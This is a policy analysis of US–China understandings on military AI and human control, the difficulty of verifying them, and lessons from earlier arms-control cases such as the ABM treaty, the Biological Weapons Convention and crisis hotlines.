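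Even knowing which data centre runs a general model reveals little about whether the military uses it. The same model can answer customers, write software and help plan an air campaign for officers hundreds of kilometres away. Satellites can find the building and estimate its electricity use, but they can't show who is using the model or for what. An inspector with enough access to find out would also see company secrets and other government work. A limit on the size of all training runs might be easier to check, because the inspector wouldn't need to know what each model was for. But it would also hold back medicine and industry, which is a serious drawback for a rule aimed at military uses.

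These difficulties favour rules about conduct over limits on what each side may own. Two governments don't need to find every machine capable of starting an attack before they agree not to let one do so. However, a breach comes to light only after it has done harm. Both understandings on military AI that American officials have announced since 2023 are about conduct.

### The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding

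In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. A Chinese government summary made the same point about human control, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, but it was unclear whether more talks would follow.

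The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries may still use AI to sort warning data, estimate whether an approaching missile is real or suggest a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might formally control the decision but rely on AI for all the information behind it.

The understanding of November 2026 is wider and much less certain. Bessent gave three versions of it in his 20 November interview, quoted in The Straits Times. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Many warships carry defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The first version seems to forbid this, while the other two would probably allow it.

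VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times, Xi called for human control of AI but didn't mention military decisions. He may have agreed to more in private, since both governments choose what to publish. Still, both governments put the nuclear principle in writing in 2024, but the only detailed account in 2026 came from one American official.

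TechRadar pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. At least three things need defining:

- **"Major".** A missile strike on an aircraft carrier is clearly major. Sinking an uncrewed patrol boat might not be, and without agreed examples each side can call its own operations minor.
- **"Involved".** An officer might approve each target, approve an area and let drones choose targets inside it, or simply watch with the power to stop an attack. If software proposes 100 targets an hour, one officer has 36 seconds for each.
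- **Checking.** Neither side has said how it would know that the other had kept a person involved, or what it would do about a breach.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Joint work on such scenarios would be a sensible task for the dialogue, because the two delegations might quickly agree on whether a particular case was acceptable, even if they could disagree for years about the word "involved".

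The two countries' existing policies leave plenty of room for disagreement. A Pentagon directive dating from 2012 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. At the United Nations in 2018, China said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined them very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. An army could follow both policies and still let drones pick their own targets inside an approved area.

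Wider nuclear diplomacy offers little support for either understanding. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms had expired in February. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reported. China's smaller arsenal gives it less incentive to accept limits and makes inspections riskier, because an attacker who knew where the weapons were would have fewer to destroy.

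### What each military went on building

On 30 September 2026, six days after Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold an AI dialogue, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is meant to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to The Epoch Times. The agreement was too recent to have prompted the plan, and it evidently didn't lead Hegseth to hold the plan back.

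Hegseth had set this direction before the presidents resumed talks on AI. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning systems that don't quite do what people intend. This is racing, because it accepts more risk to stay ahead of a rival. He also wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

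The budgets support the same conclusion. For the 2026 budget year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which it listed separately for the first time. For 2027, it requested more than $50 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone. The two requests cover different items, and Congress may approve less, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in spending. The Pentagon made both requests before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, so the 2028 request would be the first full budget that could reflect any effect of the talks on military spending.

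Washington has also resisted limits from its own suppliers. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials said they had no plans for such uses but objected to a company setting the rules. The dispute suggests that Washington would be slow to accept detailed limits from Beijing, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon wants machines to start attacks.

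Congress could make the promise of human involvement firmer by passing a law, which would be a stronger signal to China than Bessent's interview. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed.

China doesn't publish a budget for military AI, so outsiders study what its military buys. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined public contracts from 2020 and estimated that the People's Liberation Army was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon. The purchases included drones, intelligence analysis and decision support. The estimate excludes secret purchases and is now several years old. CSET later studied nearly 3,000 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many suppliers were private companies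 or universities outside the traditional state arms industry.

If the Chinese army buys from ordinary technology companies, inspectors can't separate China's military AI from its civilian AI by visiting a few arms factories. In 2025 Reuters found Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, whose general-purpose models anyone can download. Inspectors would face the same problem in the United States, where the companies that sell chatbots to the public also sell to the Pentagon.

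Chinese doctrine since 2019 has described future war as "intelligentised", with AI helping commanders understand a battle and act before the enemy can. An army that hopes to win through speed has a reason to take people out of quick decisions. But the Communist Party also insists on political control of the army, and its leaders may distrust a weapon that acts without orders. Contracts and doctrine show what an army wants, but not whether the systems work or how much freedom officers will give them in a war.

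### Military AI summits

A separate series of international summits on responsible military AI gives another view of each country's position.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed the call to action |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the blueprint | Did not endorse it |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign the declaration | Did not sign the declaration |

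None of these texts was legally binding. About 60 countries endorsed the one in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the one in A Coruña. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while rivals moved ahead. If this is true of the United States and China, Baliga and Sjöström's model implies that talking alone won't help.

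The dates suggest he may be only partly right. Two months after China declined the Seoul blueprint, Xi accepted the nuclear statement in Lima. The blueprint was much broader, and China may have been more willing to agree on one sentence with an equal than on a long text others had drafted. American policy changed with the presidency, so the missing American signature in 2026 is weak evidence of what Washington would agree to with China alone.

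### The militaries' own talks

American and Chinese military officers also meet without their presidents. These regular contacts grew in 2026, when commanders resumed direct talks after a two-year gap.

| Date and place | Meeting | Published subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 May, Hawaii | Maritime safety working group | Rules for encounters at sea and in the air |
| September, Canada | General Yang Zhibin and Admiral Samuel Paparo | No agenda published |
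| 2–3 November, Washington | Crisis communications group | Additional channels and faster communication |
| 18–20 November, Shanghai | Maritime safety working group and annual session | Encounter rules and subjects for 2027 |

Yang leads the Chinese command responsible for the Taiwan Strait, and Paparo leads American forces in the Indo-Pacific. The crisis communications group brought together Pentagon official Cynthia Carras and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese army, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) gives the dates and subjects of the maritime meetings.

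No published account of these meetings mentions AI. AI may still have come up, because the official summaries are short and the November group discussed "additional channels" without naming them. But trade negotiators run the AI dialogue and defence officials run these groups, and no public document connects the two. If an autonomous drone caused an accident at sea, it isn't clear whether the alert should go to Bessent's staff or to Carras's.

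Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that, after Xi's state visit, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By December they hadn't signed it. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing is keen but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the document should cover. Experts told the Post that the existing groups can deal with a collision between two ships or aircraft but are too junior for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

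An AI accident could start as a small incident and become a large one. Suppose an American drone boat misreads a Chinese patrol and rams it. Officers who know the encounter rules could deal with the collision, but Beijing would also want to know whether other boats run the same software and whether someone ordered the attack. Answering those questions would require engineers and probably a call between senior officials. A useful memorandum would specify who answers them and how quickly.

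Because drones have no crew at risk, incidents involving them are easier to settle, but both sides may also be more willing to take risks with them. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby, then returned it five days later after the two governments had talked. Seizing a crewed boat would have been far more dangerous.

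The military contacts have continued despite the wider rivalry. The Shanghai meeting went ahead two days after Washington tightened its chip rules. An American defence official, in remarks published by the U.S. Department of War, said that Washington wanted such communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". Keeping the contacts separate from the wider rivalry protects them when competition worsens, but it also makes them unlikely to ease the AI race.

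### Ways to check an agreement

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI begin with chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them and they are hard to hide. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a system in which governments would track who owns advanced chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full account of the training. An inspector could then read the records on a sample of chips and repeat part of the training to check the result against the developer's account. Records from a secret training run would not match any training the developer had reported.

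Such a system could check how large a model is, but it would be much less able to detect military use. An army could adapt a model that inspectors had approved for targeting with a little extra training. Many image-recognition models can be trained from scratch on a few dozen chips, too few for inspectors to realistically track.

Repeating the training also requires the developer's secret data and code. A neutral computer could do the comparison and report only whether the records match, so that no inspector sees the data or code. But each government would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the computer, which is difficult when both have skilled hackers and one government may have supplied the parts.

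Export controls protect America's lead in chips, but they make chip-based checks on a future agreement harder still. If Chinese laboratories used American chips, both countries could examine the same security features, which would be one of the simpler ways to check compliance. As China replaces those chips with its own, inspectors would need access to Chinese designs, and Beijing would have to reveal how advanced they were. Neither government is likely to admit inspectors to its military data centres at all.

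Rules about conduct need other methods, such as a sealed log. When an officer approved a strike, a computer would generate a short code from the record. Changing even one word of the record would produce a different code. The computer would later send the code to the other government, which could learn nothing about the strike from the code alone. After an accident, the state could release that one record, and the other side could use the code to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

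This would expose far less than an inspection, but it would also prove less. A code would be valid even if the record behind it were false, and an accurate record couldn't show whether the officer had thought about the target or pressed a button every 36 seconds. The number of codes might also reveal how busy a force was, so an army would want to send them in batches. In a war, it would probably stop sending them. Sealed logs could help explain a peacetime accident, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check from outside that people are making the decisions in a battle.

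### How far narrow rules could go

One could conclude that military rivalry makes the talks futile. Washington restricts China's access to chips largely because of what the Chinese army might do with them, and friendlier relations over civilian AI won't remove that fear. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in December that the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China", but in the same discussion he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. Even if Beijing believed him, it could still see reasons to build AI faster.

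Military uses of AI limit what the talks can do about the pace of development, but the two countries can still agree on some military rules. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, despite a bitter dispute over technology and without inspections. Neither leader gains by letting a computer control his own arsenal, and both would suffer from a mistake, so each has reason to keep the agreement whatever the other does.

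By the same reasoning, such rules will fail on a battlefield full of jamming, where a drone that can choose targets without a radio link has a large advantage over one that can't. A country that kept a promise to keep a person involved would give up that advantage, and it couldn't tell whether its enemy was doing the same. The Shenzhen understanding covers both kinds of decision, which makes it more ambitious than the nuclear statement and harder to believe.

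Peacetime encounters between uncrewed craft look like the best next subject for the talks. Neither navy gains much from letting a patrol drone set its own passing distance from a foreign ship, and a collision could hurt both. The two could agree that every uncrewed craft must identify itself, keep a set distance and have a named duty officer whom the other side can reach. Each navy could observe whether the other's craft kept their distance, without having to inspect the inside of them. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems.

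A rule like this would do little to slow the race. It might ease the fear that the other side's machines could start a fight before anyone had decided to, which would give a government slightly less reason to automate its own response. It could also make commanders more comfortable deploying more drones. Neither effect is likely to change how fast laboratories train new models.

In a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network (2026). The coming change of American president might make it possible between the US and China, but it could just as easily end their present contacts.

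For now, the maritime group is the most practical place to begin. Its members already review how ships and aircraft behave near each other, and in Shanghai they agreed on topics for their 2027 meeting but did not publish them. If uncrewed craft are among those topics, the two militaries will have started work on a rule that each can see the other following.

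## What earlier talks between rival powers changed

In earlier talks between rivals, it also mattered whether each side could see the other keeping its word. Four cases left good evidence of what governments did afterwards: an agreement on commercial hacking, a treaty on missile defence, a ban on biological weapons, and crisis hotlines between governments.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

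On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. The two countries also began ministerial talks on cybercrime and agreed on a hotline for urgent cases.

The most detailed public count of what followed is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. *Redline Drawn* covers 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. In nearly three and a half years of records, it found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them on American networks. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, read the report's chart of active break-ins as showing 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month from the autumn of 2015. A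 break-in can last for months, so the same one may be counted in more than one month.

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought Beijing was keeping its promise. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) put the number of intrusions at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. At most about 10 of that drop came after autumn 2015, so the agreement can explain only about a seventh of it, unless hackers stopped early because they expected a deal. FireEye saw an extra dip shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

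The decline in Chinese hacking fits the timing of American pressure better than that of the summit. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, its first such charges against another state's personnel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers, and a few weeks before the summit the press reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. John Carlin, who oversaw the department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 charges when discussing the decline, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

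FireEye also attributed the fall to publicity about Chinese hacking since 2013 and to Xi's reorganisation of the army, which brought its hackers under tighter control. His campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private business. The fall may have been smaller than it appeared, because FireEye's data came mainly from its own customers and careful intruders are harder to detect.

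The agreement may still have helped to keep the number low. Obama had threatened sanctions, and the talks gave Xi a way to avoid them. But the restraint was incomplete and didn't last. Within nine months of the agreement, 13 of the groups had broken into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the deal. A month later, the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and their ministers had not held cybercrime talks since October 2017. The trade war, the end of the talks, or a decision that the stolen technology was worth the risk could explain why the hacking picked up again.

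This case closely resembles the theft of AI models. A company can find intruders in its own network, and an AI company can look for signs that a rival has copied its model or trained on its answers. A promise not to steal models would therefore be partly checkable without inspectors, unlike a promise to train models more slowly, because breaking that promise would leave no victim to notice. Motives would also be hard to judge, as they were in 2015. FireEye often saw groups take information, such as navigation technology, that could have served a company or an army equally well.

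### Scientists and the missile defence treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many American scientists thought these defences would make both countries less safe. Suppose each side has 100 missiles. If one builds a defence that can stop 30, the other can offset it by adding 30 missiles, probably for less money. Defences could also give each side a reason to strike first. An attacker that destroyed 75 of the other side's missiles would face only 25 in return, and its defence could stop them all.

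The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced this reasoning to a community of American strategists and scientists, who first won over their own government and then spread the idea to the Soviet Union. Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) reports that Henry Kissinger, the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner took part in an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960. The idea reached Moscow mainly through the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought Soviet and Western scientists together since 1957. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argued that these contacts changed Soviet policy.

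Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checked that argument step by step. The evidence is strongest that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. Two Americans who knew the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation found him more sympathetic to limits in late 1964, after several informal meetings, than he had been that January. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* names two senior scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then helped to persuade their government. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* in Physics Today, a group of Soviet scientists wrote years later that American physicists had convinced the group's senior colleagues that missile defence was futile and would speed up the arms race. The group was asking whether the Americans had changed their minds, so it had a reason to stress the earlier agreement.

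The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) recalls in *On Libya Antimissile defense* that his superior at the foreign ministry told him to collect every American approach on missile defence, including those made through Pugwash scholars. In late 1965 or early 1966 he took the results to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and drafted a request for the Politburo to study the problem, which Gromyko signed at once. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet missile defence programme, then called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him how anyone could forbid defence. In March 1966 Moscow nevertheless told its ambassador in Washington to sound out the Americans.

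Timerbaev's account supports the claim that expert meetings reached policymakers, but it also shows how hard it is to separate these meetings from official contacts. The first approach he lists came in January 1964 from two American officials, defence secretary Robert McNamara and arms control director William Foster.

By December 1967 unofficial and official contact had almost merged. Before flying to a scientists' meeting in Moscow, the American participants met officials in Washington. The Russia specialists there thought the most useful result would be bringing Moscow into official talks, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). On the Soviet side, the silent observers in the back row included a first deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

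The record of that meeting, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, shows the scientists discussing how each side's arms decisions drove the other's. The engineer Jack Ruina said that opponents of missile defence in the United States found it hard to argue for holding back when the Soviet Union might not. George Rathjens said the Americans were putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences and were "perhaps" overreacting. Shchukin disputed that link. The Soviet hosts had proposed discussing how to keep missile defences "thin", although their prime minister had defended such systems to President Lyndon Johnson six months earlier.

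Cost, parity and technical failure are the main rival explanations for the treaty. In the 1964 approach, the American side estimated that a major system would cost $15–20 billion or more, according to Nazarkin (2021). Evangelista himself lists the economic burden on the Soviet Union and the rough equality of the two nuclear forces among the conditions that favoured cooperation. The defences around Moscow were also poor. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), American officials thought in 1966 that a few missiles with decoys could overwhelm them, and it later emerged that the system's designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles. If Soviet leaders had lost faith in the system, they would have given up little by limiting it.

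Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have lost faith in the technology and would have signed anyway, or they may still have had hopes for it and signed because the scientists persuaded them. These explanations overlap, because the leaders may have learned from the same scientists that the technology didn't work. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that American supporters of the treaty wanted different things from it, including disarmament, stability and military advantage.

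The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep two small missile defence sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. Satellites could see the launchers and the very large radars that a national system would need. In 1983 American intelligence found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, and Moscow admitted the breach in 1989. Rani doubts that the treaty slowed the nuclear race much. Neither country had plans to build a full defence soon, and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing fast. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but both sides could still put more warheads on each missile.

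Evangelista is cautious about applying this history to China. The Soviet economy was smaller than America's and falling further behind, whereas China's has grown relative to America's. Meetings between scientists were rare in the Cold War and are now common, so each one matters less. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that some Soviet scientists had. Missile defence had no commercial customers, whereas a limit on AI in general would cost both countries a great deal of income. The closest equivalent would therefore be a limit on a dangerous capability that few people want to buy, such as a system's ability to rewrite its own goals.

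### A ban that nobody could check

At the 1967 meeting in Moscow, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked whether the United States would sign large cuts in missiles, since it had refused to sign a ban on chemical warfare. Wiesner replied that biological and chemical weapons were "not inspectable" and that inspection was the key. In April 1972, a month before the missile defence treaty, the two governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

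The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The researcher Milton Leitenberg told the US Congress in his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a large testing ground. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, an organisation that Moscow founded in 1973 as a civilian cover.

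Outsiders learned of the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme slowly. An anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The first detailed inside account reached the West in October 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain, 16 years after Biopreparat began work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*.

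If fear of a secret American programme had driven the expansion, better talks might have prevented it. President Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, but American intelligence had fed Moscow false information. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that this deception did not influence the decision to break the convention. New methods in genetics are another possible cause. A leading Soviet biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the country needed such weapons. His reported role complicates the lesson of the missile defence treaty, since scientists with access to leaders can argue for weapons as well as against them. The evidence on motives is thin, because most of the insiders who have spoken worked for Biopreparat and lacked the clearance to know why the leadership acted.

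Moscow might have expanded the programme even without a convention, so the expansion cannot be attributed to the ban. But the ban did make cheating more advantageous, because other countries had given up the same weapons.

In a draft report written that September, which Evangelista found in a Russian archive, Millionshchikov listed the convention among the treaties he thought had come from Pugwash proposals. Although the signatures alone would make it count as a success for expert dialogue, what Soviet laboratories did next made it one of the worst failures in arms control.

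According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, staff at the Soviet organization split their time about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes, so a visitor to a weapons plant could have seen real medical work. Inspectors of military AI would have the same difficulty telling civilian work from military work. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which neither government has published, is even weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention was.

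### Crisis lines and suspended talks

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963, the US and Soviet governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter. The line opened on 30 August, and operators tested it every hour.

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. Without that explanation, the Soviets could have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the war. Ambassadors might have delivered the same explanation in time, so nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline message.

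The hotline survived periods when other talks stopped. According to the U.S. State Department, Soviet leaders had delayed arms negotiations by tying them to Vietnam and the Middle East. The two governments were about to announce formal talks in August 1968 when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin until November 1969. In late 1983 Moscow walked out of talks on nuclear missiles, yet in July 1984 the two governments agreed to add a fax link to the hotline. None of this restrained the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in the year the hotline opened to about 40,000 in 1986.

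Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries have been much less durable:

- **August 2022.** After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on maritime safety.
- **February 2023.** American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.
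- **July 2024.** China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two sides had restarted them only eight months earlier.

Beijing chose not to talk in 2023, even though the two defence ministries had a telephone link that they had agreed to set up in 2008. Chinese strategists have long argued that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which would make refusing to talk a form of pressure. The Soviet Union had stronger reasons to keep its line open, because it had come close to war over Cuba and for much of the Cold War had nuclear forces comparable to America's.

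The comparison isn't quite fair to China, because the Moscow hotline linked national leaders, while most of the Chinese contacts were routine meetings between officials. Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, while the military talks were still frozen. Xi agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months after China suspended the nuclear talks. In a dispute, Beijing seems more willing to suspend talks between officials than meetings between the presidents.

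### What the cases predict for the AI talks

| Case | Could outsiders see the behaviour? | Penalty for a breach | Did contact survive a crisis? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly, from victims' networks | Sanctions and prosecutions | No, the talks lapsed after 2017 | Fewer detected break-ins for a few years, mostly from before the deal |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | The other side could leave the treaty and build | Yes, after a 15-month delay before the treaty | Defences stayed small while warheads multiplied |
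| Biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly at all | A complaint that Moscow could veto | The convention did, but it restrained little | The Soviet programme grew |
| Moscow hotline, 1963 | Yes, messages arrived or they didn't | None | Yes | Faster messages between leaders |
| US–China military contacts | Yes, calls went unanswered | None | No, China suspended them | No lasting improvement |

The clearest difference between the agreements was how easily the other side could see violations. Both superpowers largely kept a limit on missile defences, which satellites could monitor, while the Soviet Union broke a ban on biological weapons, which it could make out of sight in a vaccine factory. Motive may also explain the difference, because missile defences were expensive and worked badly, whereas Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having. An AI agreement is therefore most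 likely to hold if it restricts something that outsiders can see and that neither country badly wants to do. A ban on sending AI agents into the other country's hospitals and power stations would meet both conditions fairly well, but an agreement to slow the training of ordinary commercial models would meet neither.

The hacking case suggests that a credible threat can produce restraint before anyone signs an agreement. The AI talks lack such a threat. Washington's strongest means of pressure is access to chips. American officials could offer licences for H200 chips in return for a pledge not to steal AI models, and withdraw them after a proven theft. The threat's effect might not last, because it would weaken as China built its own chips.

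Judging by its conduct from 2022 to 2024, Beijing would probably suspend the AI sessions after a large arms sale to Taiwan or another serious insult, though they might well resume. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the missile talks by 15 months, and the American and Chinese militaries went about as long without most of their regular meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But 15 months is about twice the estimated gap between the best American and Chinese AI models, so experts could return to discuss systems that did not exist when they last met.

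The incident channel needs more protection than the negotiations do, because an alert about a runaway agent is most valuable when relations are bad. The Moscow hotline is a simple model. It was separate from the arms talks, it reached the top of both governments, and its operators sent test messages every hour, even when their leaders were in dispute. Separating the AI channel from the trade talks and testing it daily would make it easier to notice when one side stops responding, though no arrangement can force either president to answer.

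Even a successful agreement may not slow the overall race. After the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union spent less effort on missile defence and more on warheads. If the United States and China limited the size of training runs, their laboratories could use the spare computing power to run more copies of existing models or find more efficient methods. Negotiators would need to watch total computing power as well as the size of training runs.
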